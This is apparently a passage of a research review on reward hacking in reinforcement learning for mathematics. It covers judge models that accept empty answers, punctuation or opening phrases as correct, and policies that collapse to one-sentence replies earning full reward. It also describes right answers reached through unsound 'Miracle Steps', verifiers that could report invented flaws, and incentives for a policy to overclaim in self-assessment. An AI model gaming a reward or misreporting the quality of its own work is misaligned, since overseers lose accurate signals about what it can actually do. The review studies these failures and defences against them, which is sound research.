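| Su's judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.1 |

All of these models are old. The newest general-purpose one, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the rates don't describe the judges a developer would choose today.

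A judge's result on one dataset was a poor predictor of its result on another. Claude accepted each empty answer at most 4.1 percent of the time on the multi-subject set, but on MATH it accepted a blank space 57.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o did worst on GSM8K, where it accepted one opening phrase for 53.6 percent of the questions, and best on the much harder AIME problems.

The GPT-4o figures also matter for studies that use the model as the gold judge, as Huang and colleagues did. In their runs, GPT-4o correctly rejected the braces and gibberish. If a policy had learned to output an opening phrase, the gold judge might have approved some of the same empty answers as the training judge, which would have led them to underestimate the hacking.

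Su's judge did far better than Qwen2.5-72B, whose verdicts it had learned to copy. Few of the answers in its training data would have contained no solution, so the data would have included few of the larger model's mistakes on such answers.

### Why a judge would accept nothing as an answer

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the answer they are supposed to grade. They occasionally saw Claude do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge with nothing to solve. In a separate experiment, they asked the judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. These are the average acceptance rates, in percent:

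| Judge and test set | Original prompt | Without the question | With reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-subject | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
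| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

Removing the question almost eliminated the false positives in mathematics, as the explanation predicts. The results with reasoning also fit the explanation. Both judges accepted empty answers most often on the easiest mathematics problems and least often on the hardest, and two Llama judges followed the same order. A judge that works out a grade-school problem will usually arrive at the reference answer and may then approve whatever it is grading, but on an AIME problem it will often get a different answer.

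The explanation fits the original prompt less well. A judge that can write only one word has no room to solve a competition problem, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted 54 percent of the empty answers on AIME. Perhaps it was checking whether the reference looked like a plausible answer, which would require seeing the question but not solving it.

Leaving out the question is an easy precaution when the final answer can be compared on its own. It isn't always possible in other subjects, because the judge may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also helped the 72-billion-parameter judge only a little on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many fields.

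Reasoning and voting improved the judges in *Generative Verifiers* but did not reliably help here. They made the larger Qwen judge better on three of the five sets and the smaller one worse on every set. The researchers changed both at once, so the results don't separate their effects. Voting probably helped little, because it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

Polling different judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such correlated errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

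### Whether a larger judge is safer

Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges after finding that Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and resistance to empty answers. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers but agreed too little with human verdicts to be useful for ordinary grading (kappa 0.10). Acceptance of empty answers rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

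Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their attack test, the larger general Qwen2.5 models mostly had lower acceptance rates: 6.2 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7 at 7 billion, 2.2 at 14 billion, 2.6 at 32 billion and 1.2 at 72 billion. The largest judge accepted at most 10.0 percent of any one type of attack.

The two studies used different attacks, but that can't explain the whole gap, because both included a comma. In Zhao's test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the comma as a correct answer for 77 percent of the MATH questions. Huang's symbols did not include the opening phrases that worked so well for Zhao, so Huang's low averages are little evidence of how judges respond to those phrases.

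The prompts differed more. In Huang's accuracy tests, the prompt for untrained judges included an instruction to reject nonsense, left out the question, and presented the policy's output as an "extracted answer". Zhao's prompt included the question and presented the output as a "solution process" in which the judge had to find the final answer. A comma presented as an extracted answer clearly does not equal 0.3, but an opening phrase presented as a solution process might be mistaken for the start of a solution. Huang's judges also wrote out their reasoning, though in Zhao's experiments writing out reasoning did not protect Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K or MATH.

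The datasets may also have mattered. Huang used only mathematics questions, while Zhao's five sets included subjects with long reference answers, which are harder to compare with a response.

Whether the prompt includes the question seems the most likely explanation. Without the question, Zhao's acceptance rates for Qwen2.5-72B on the three mathematics sets fell to between 0 and 2.8 percent, similar to Huang's. The 72-billion-parameter judge also now did at least as well as the 7-billion one on all three, although the smaller judge was still safer on the other two sets. This explanation assumes that Huang used the same prompt in the attack test as in the accuracy tests, which the paper doesn't state outright.

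So neither study supports a general rule about size. The same model accepted 88 percent of empty answers on GSM8K, but none when the researchers deleted the question from its prompt. A developer has to test the judge with the prompt, the answer format and the kind of question that the training run will use.

Newer models may be less likely to accept empty answers, but the evidence is limited. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a search for a judge that would accept at least one of a set of worthless answers, drawn from both earlier studies, about 10 percent of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B met this criterion with its reasoning mode turned off, and Qwen3.8-27B did not. Both are open models from one family, and Qwen3.8-27B may still have accepted some of the answers less often.

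### Training on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the weakness by adding answers without solutions to the judge's training data. They started from the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues used to train their judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only its first sentence, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all of these sentences as wrong answers and fine-tuned Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set, calling the resulting judges Master-RMs.

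The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the empty answers 0.1 percent of the time on average, and no single answer more than 2.9 percent of the time on any dataset. The training data contained none of the ten test answers and no examples of bare punctuation, but the judge learned to reject bare punctuation too.

The added examples explain only part of the improvement. Su's judge, which has the same base model and training data but lacks those examples, already accepted answers with no solution only 1.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. It remained weak mainly on NaturalReasoning, where it accepted a blank space 11.5 percent of the time. The new judge reduced that to 0.1 percent.

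A judge can avoid accepting answers that contain no solution by rejecting too much, so the researchers also checked the new judge on ordinary answers and found no clear loss of accuracy. On 500 answers that five of them had graded by hand, it agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.90, against 0.91 for Su's judge. It scored 94.5 percent on VerifyBench, half a point lower than Su's judge, and 84.4 percent on the harder version, about two points higher.

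This repair is narrow, though, because the added examples teach the judge only that the beginning of a solution is not a solution. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing phrases that normally come near the end, such as a model's claim that it has checked its work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found that judges also accepted short inputs outside Zhao's hand-picked set, although the main failure rate it reports is an upper bound.

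Truncated answers don't test whether a judge can catch a persuasive mistake in a complete solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use their judges in reinforcement learning, but all their evidence comes from fixed answers. They don't report a training run with a Master-RM as the reward. A natural test would have been to repeat the run that collapsed, changing only the judge.

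### Reward models that score each step

The judges in these experiments compared a final answer with a reference. Process reward models instead score each step, which might make them less likely to reward an empty answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with open models from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families.

They first edited existing solutions and measured how much the reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good verifier should give a solution about the same reward when only its wording or length changes, and these edits lowered the average reward by no more than 0.04. Errors produced less consistent results. When they changed the numbers in the question but left the solution as it was, the Qwen model's reward fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. When they inserted an unfounded assumption, the rewards fell by 0.78 and 0.15 respectively.

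Skywork's small reaction to the assumptions may be partly reasonable. In the published example, the inserted text adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the original calculation that follows could still be correct. The results for swapped questions are also unclear. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably detected when a solution belonged to another question and Qwen mostly didn't, but in the paper's table of averages the fall is smaller for Skywork (0.20) than for Qwen (0.32).

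Tiwari and colleagues then used the models as rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a one-sentence statement that it would solve the problem step by step.

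This is almost the same failure as in Zhao's run, though the reward model is very different. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole answer. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. The Qwen model, unlike the small Skywork model, had also resisted a deliberate search for text that would inflate its scores, but this resistance did not predict what would happen in training.

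The Skywork policy still wrote long solutions. To see what the reward model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording reduced it to 0.472. The style of the answers therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The rest didn't come from solving more problems, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

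In the earlier test, rewording barely changed the reward. That test used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model can ignore style in typical solutions and still favour the particular style a policy learns.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these reward models detect fluent text instead of verifying reasoning. This claim is too broad, because the Qwen model reacted strongly to changed numbers. The training experiment was also a harsh test, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solves very few AIME problems, and even a perfect reward would have had little correct work to reinforce. A stronger policy might have gained more from real solutions. The researchers recommend combining step scores with a check of the final answer, which would have rejected the one-sentence reply.

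## Training on proofs with a verifier whose findings are checked

Checking the final answer can't catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. It also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. In both cases, a judge has to read the argument.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Human annotators then read 403 of its solutions with correct final answers and judged 152 of them (38 percent) unsound.

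Some of the faults were small. The most common type was skipping a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Others were worse. In one problem, a three-step transformation was applied to a point six times, and the model had to find where the point had started. The model counted each step as a full repetition, so it reversed the transformation only twice. Its answer was right only because applying this transformation twice returns every point to its original position.

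The researchers were most interested in what they call Miracle Steps, where the correct result appears without a valid derivation. In one example, a wrong equation leads to x = −827 and the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. To find the source of such results, they made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83 percent of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other kinds of unsound solution. The model had probably memorised some of the answers before this training began, although the researchers acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A reward for the final answer strengthens this shortcut as much as it does real reasoning.

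Larger models also reached right answers by unsound reasoning. On 32 questions where the small model's reasoning was unsound every time it got the answer right, GPT-5 got 29 right, with unsound reasoning for 4 of them. OpenAI's o4-mini got 25 right, with unsound reasoning for 12. These questions were chosen for being troublesome and the models date from 2025, so the figures don't measure how common unsound solutions are in general or in today's models.

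### Scoring the reasoning against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a judge that scores the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, designed to let any valid method earn full marks. A rubric might give points for checking the necessary conditions and explaining how one step leads to the next. Gemini then scored a range of solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to reproduce its scores. The judge reads the problem, rubric and solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. This score is the policy's reward.

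This judge detected unsound solutions better than a process reward model or a Qwen model that had only a list of common faults. But 17.6 percent of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model for 200 steps, one with each reward. They gave each copy 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem and counted a problem as solved if Gemini approved both the reasoning and the answer of at least one attempt. The copy trained on final answers solved 26.7 percent of the problems, and the copy trained with rubrics solved 62.6 percent. Across the test problems, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Small errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

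Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the judge's training scores and evaluated the results, so it could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The human annotations show no sign of this, but they show a much smaller improvement.

| Reward in training | Right answers that annotators checked | Sound | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

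The rubric-trained model gave more right answers and more sound solutions, but a third of its right answers still had unsound reasoning. The two sets of results can both be correct because a problem counts as solved if at least one of a thousand attempts is sound. The number of solved problems can therefore more than double while the typical solution, which is what a user would read, improves only a little.

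### A verifier that could invent flaws

Gemini could write a rubric only for problems it could solve. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge that could find the flaws in a proof without a reference solution or a rubric for that problem. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, this judge, called the verifier, provides the reward for a policy that writes proofs.

They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof, listing any problems it found, and then predict the experts' score. If s is the expert score and s′ the verifier's, its reward was

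R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the experts scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This formula does not depend on the content of the analysis. If the experts gave a proof 0 because of a gap in its third step, a verifier that also gives 0 but wrongly faults the first step earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised that their verifier could score well while reporting flaws that don't exist. The chat judges trained only on verdicts had a similar weakness, and their reasons usually got worse. The weakness matters more here because the policy is supposed to use the analysis to repair its proofs.

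Training on verdicts alone can also damage the judge's writing. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 8 to 32 billion parameters to decide only whether a proof was right or wrong. A random guess gets the reward for a correct verdict half the time, so training sometimes reinforced repetitive or broken reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. In the failed runs they inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 steps of the first such outputs. They added a second language model that cancelled the reward whenever it found this kind of text. This second model checks only for visible faults in the writing, so a fluent analysis of an invented flaw would still pass.

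### Checking the flaws the verifier reports

DeepSeek's solution was to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to read the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. Experts first scored a set of analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their scores. Its score, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

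A verifier that predicts the right score now gets no reward if all the flaws it reports are imaginary, and half the reward if only some are real. It also loses half if its score doesn't fit the flaws it found, for example if it reports a trivial omission and gives the proof 0.

The meta-verifier doesn't look for flaws that the verifier missed. It is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even when the proof is obviously wrong. This makes sense because the other part of the reward already penalises missed flaws through the predicted score. It also makes the meta-verifier's job easier, since checking a particular step for a gap takes less work than searching the whole proof for one.

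With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so the verifier could have learned to score higher without its analyses improving that much. New expert scores for the same analyses would be better evidence.

A small experiment in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support. They trained a 35-billion-parameter proof verifier in two ways, rewarding either its verdicts alone or both its verdicts and its reasons. Their meta-verifier could compare the reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof, an easier task than the one DeepSeek set. The verifier that was also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1 percent of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3 percent for the other. Both accepted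 about the same share of sound proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections amounts to a few proofs at most.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues could now train the policy with the verifier's score as the reward, but they also wanted the policy to find and fix its own mistakes before giving its final proof. When they asked the policy to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

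They therefore made the policy end every answer with an analysis and a score of its own proof, in the same format the verifier uses. If the layout is correct, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives itself, and R_meta is the quality of the policy's self-analysis. About three quarters of the available reward is for the proof and one quarter is for the self-assessment.

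Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0.5. The proof earns 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the policy also gives itself 0.5 and its analysis is sound, it earns the full 0.24 for the self-assessment, or 0.62 in total. If it gives itself a perfect 1, its score is off by 0.5, so the self-assessment earns at most 0.12 and the total is at most 0.50. The table shows other cases.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Quality of the self-analysis | Reward |
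|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sound | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Worthless (the flaw is invented) | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Sound | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Sound | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Worthless | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | Sound | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

A false claim of perfection would usually earn the 0.50, because the meta-verifier accepts an analysis that reports no flaws, so the penalty for overclaiming is usually only 0.12. The reward still favours improving a proof over admitting its flaws, since a worthless proof with a completely honest self-assessment earns less than any proof the verifier scores at 0.5.

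The formula may also encourage some overconfidence. Suppose a proof may contain a gap, and the verifier will score it either 1 or 0.5. A self-assessment that reports the gap receives a reward of 0.24 if the gap is real and 0 otherwise. One that claims the proof is perfect receives 0.24 if the verifier gives a 1 and 0.12 if it gives a 0.5. Under these assumptions, claiming perfection has the higher expected reward whenever the proof has more than a one in three chance of scoring 1.

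The reward for honesty also depends on agreement with the verifier. If the policy detects a real flaw that the verifier has missed, it earns at most 0.88 for reporting the flaw and 1.00 for omitting it. The reward therefore trains the policy to report the flaws that the verifier is likely to find, and the rest of its self-assessment can only be as good as the verifier.

The self-scores were informative. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the policy wrote and revised 32 proofs per problem. The proofs it rated highest received clearly better scores from the verifier than its average proof. This test can't detect mistakes that the policy and the verifier both overlook, because the verifier did the scoring.

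### Labelling new proofs automatically

To stop the verifier from falling behind as the policy improved, Shao and colleagues retrained it on the policy's newer proofs, which meant that somebody or something had to label those proofs. They eventually automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and a majority of them must confirm the finding.
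3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in their checks, but they give no figures.

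The procedure works well for flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If a single analysis finds a flaw 10 percent of the time, at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it 97 percent of the time, and retraining can then teach the verifier to find it more often. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, every proof with that flaw gets a label of 1. The next verifier learns to score such proofs as perfect, and the policy earns full reward for writing more of them. Only someone outside the loop, such as an expert reading a random sample of the proofs labelled 1, would notice the flaw.

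### Which results the experts graded

The contest results came from a very large search. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses, so a single problem could involve more than 8,000 proofs. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof.

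| Test | Problems | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 12 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Above Google DeepMind's IMO system on the easier half, competitive on the harder half |
| DeepSeek's own problems | 91 | DeepSeek's verifier | Above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
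| IMO 2024 shortlist | 31 | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose with repeated revision |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on DeepSeek's own problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its policy to score well with the kind of verifier that did the grading, while the other two models had no such training.

The expert grades suggest that the policy had not learned to exploit the verifier. Proofs that passed all 64 checks were right, and when the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. The policy had trained against the verifier, and the search then picked the proofs that the verifier scored highest out of thousands, so if the policy had learned to write convincing but wrong proofs, they should have shown up in that selection. Raychev's and Huang's judges failed under much less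 optimization pressure.

The three contests have only 24 problems, however, and solutions to the 2024 ones were public long before the model's release, so the model may have seen some of them. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained without the meta-verifier, or expert scores at different points in a training run. The results show that the whole system worked on these problems, but it isn't clear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

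### Accepting a proof only if every check accepts it

DeepSeek's search stopped early only when a proof passed every check. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this rule separately in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They argue that a verifier often overlooks serious errors but seldom invents them, so a single rejection should count for more than several approvals. Majority voting, which lets several approvals outweigh a single rejection, made almost no difference in their experiments.

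If the checks were independent, requiring eight approvals would be very effective at catching flaws. If each check finds a given flaw 40 percent of the time, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 percent. But each check also rejects some sound proofs. If that happens 3 percent of the time, the chance that a sound proof passes all eight is 0.97⁸, or about 78 percent, so the rule would reject about 22 percent of sound proofs.

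Kong and colleagues used eight checks in their final verifier, which could see a reference solution. The next table compares its results on the 94 test proofs with those expected under independence. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two rows.

| | One check | Eight checks if independent | Eight checks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 77.0% | More than 99.9% | 85.0% |
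| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Balanced F1 | 79.1 | 32 | 82.1 |

The measured results differ greatly from what independent checks would produce, because the verifier mostly reaches the same verdict every time it reads a proof, whether right or wrong. Eight checks caught only 8 percentage points more of the flawed proofs, and 15 percent got past all eight. They also rejected far fewer sound proofs than independent checks would have.

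This is expected when every check uses the same network and instructions. Some flaws are obvious, and nearly every check finds them. Others depend on knowledge the model lacks or an assumption it tends to accept, so rereading the proof doesn't help. Random sampling changes the wording of the analysis and sometimes where it starts, but not the model's knowledge.

Combining different models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three open models from different companies grade 1,000 olympiad solutions, giving them a reference solution for each. Requiring all three to approve a proof, instead of a majority, raised the share of accepted proofs that had also passed with human graders from 74.4 to 85.5 percent, but lowered the share of good proofs accepted from 91.2 to 77.7 percent.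 All three models accepted about 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, compared with about 3 expected from their individual error rates if their mistakes were independent.

Yang and colleagues had similar trouble when they labelled training data. They kept a proof only if five judgments from three models all agreed, and then had people check samples from 30 groups of proofs. In 12 groups, people disagreed with the unanimous models too often for the labels to be usable.

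Making the checks different from one another may work better. Huang, Tang and colleagues had the verifier read the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check found an error. With GPT-5-mini and at most seven checks per proof, this raised the share of flawed proofs the verifier caught from about 68 to 84 percent, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92 to 86 percent. The method also did better than rereading the whole proof with a similar amount of computation. Perhaps a model is less likely to overlook a gap in a plausible argument when it has to focus on a few lines.

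Some of the proofs that this rule seems to reject wrongly may contain real errors. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had given full marks. GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of them and a minor one in another 9, and only 2 of its objections were nonsense. For a much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Requiring unanimous approval is therefore a better idea with a strong verifier than with a weak one.

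Rewarding a proof only when every check approves it should remove most of the occasional false approvals, but it does much less about the flaws that every check misses, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit. Kong and colleagues used their eight-check verifier to grade a benchmark and didn't train a policy against it.

### Proof verification in late 2026

General models are still unreliable at this task when they have no reference solution. Kong and colleagues tested eleven of them on 888 proofs in university-level mathematics, which experts had annotated. These are some of the results, in percent:

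| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdicts only | Balanced F1, verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Gemini and Claude accepted more than half of the flawed proofs, so they would be poor sources of reward for a policy that rarely writes sound proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter but rejected a fifth of the sound proofs, nearly always for omissions or notation that the experts considered acceptable. Every model did worse when it also had to give the right reasons.

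These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier's verdicts had varied. They also counted a proof as flawed if it contained any error, even a small one that was easy to fix, so a model lost marks for accepting a proof with a slip in notation. Newer models may also do better.

Judging a proof is much easier with a reference solution. In Grayzel's tests, which provided one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass or fail decisions on 87.5 percent of a 200-proof sample. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5 percent and cost about a hundred times as much. The difference in agreement is too small to rank the two models. In Kong's test, GPT-OSS-120B had no reference solution and rejected only 38.7 percent of flawed proofs. The two tests used different mathematics, so their results aren't directly comparable,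 but developers who have reference solutions should clearly use them.

Giving partial credit is harder than deciding between pass and fail. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same grade only 58 percent of the time, but were within one point of each other 85 percent of the time. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, a model judge and three experts mostly agreed moderately, and the judge seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions.

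Formal proofs avoid most of these problems because a program can check every step. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) builds its training method on such checks. But somebody has to translate the problem into a formal language first, and the translation can be wrong. Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover much more of research mathematics.

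## Training a model on written critiques

DeepSeek's policy used the verifier's analyses to revise its proofs, but its training reward came from scores. A score can make a failed solution less likely without showing which line was wrong, whereas a critique can locate the error and suggest a repair. If the policy makes the repair successfully, the trainer has a correct answer that the policy might never have found alone.

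Written critiques matter most when every answer in a group fails, because GRPO then gives no signal. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 200 short programming tasks, using groups of four answers, and 83 percent of the answers earned no reward. Even if those failures were spread evenly over the tasks, nearly half the groups would contain no successful answer.

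Researchers use critiques in three main ways:

- They train a model to write critiques, and then have it answer questions directly.
- They let the policy revise a failed answer after reading a critique, and train it on the revision.
- They train the critic, rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions.

### One problem from answer to update

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a revision. The policy had to list the moves from a start square to a destination without crossing any obstacles. It first answered that no route existed. The critic replied that moving down to square (1,1) was allowed, and the policy then gave a correct route, "right, down, down, down". With plain GRPO, the policy got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid.

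A trainer could use this revision by following the rules of Critique-GRPO, a method described below. Suppose the policy answers "infeasible" seven times and gets a reward of 0 each time. The critic comments on each answer, the policy revises them, and the trainer adds one correct revision to the group with a reward of 1. The mean reward of the eight answers is then 0.125. The method subtracts this mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125.

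The trainer then removes the critique and makes the policy more likely to answer the original question with the revision. This step is essential because the policy usually won't have a critique to read when people use it.

### Imitating critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to reproduce critiques of answers, rather than good answers as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a dataset built from educational websites, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. GPT-4o judged about 56 percent of the answers correct. Training maximises log P(c | x, y), the log probability of critique c given question x and answer y.

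They compared this with fine-tuning on three other sets of 50,000 examples. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Original answers | Answers GPT-4o approved | Answers GPT-4o wrote | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

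Training on GPT-4o's own answers is the fairest baseline, because it uses the same teacher and the same number of questions. Training on critiques did better on all three models, though by only 3.5 points on the only non-Qwen model. Longer training texts don't explain the gain, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when trained on shorter critiques. It scored 52.0 when trained on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

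Wang, Yue and Chen also report that their method nearly matched a reinforcement learning run, averaging 50.2 on five benchmarks against the run's 50.9, with 8 GPU-hours of training instead of 1,152. That comparison does not include the cost of 50,000 critiques from GPT-4o.

A later paper, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used critique fine-tuning as a baseline and found much smaller gains. Over eight benchmarks, critique fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.0 to 34.8, while fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to 33.0. On Qwen3-8B, critique fine-tuning reached 54.2, below the 56.3 from worked solutions. The paper used different questions and a different mix of benchmarks, so this isn't a direct replication, but the results suggest the ten-point advantage on Qwen2.5-7B was specific to the original set-up. There,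 training on GPT-4o's answers left the model slightly worse than before, so critiques may have looked so good partly because imitating answers did some damage.

### Learning from revisions during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues developed Critique-GRPO after studying which problems a model still fails once GRPO stops improving it. Their GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts at 29 percent of its training questions. When they gave it step-by-step critiques of these failures, written by GPT-4o, and asked it to revise its answers, it solved 55 percent of the failed questions at least once. It solved only 7 percent when the critique was just "The generated solution is incorrect", and adding the reference answer made no difference. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with fewer persistent failures, solved 20 percent with the step-by-step critiques, 9 percent with the one-sentence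 critique and 11 percent when the reference answer was added to that sentence.

Critique-GRPO brings these revisions into the training loop:

1. The policy writes seven answers to a question. A rule-based verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0.
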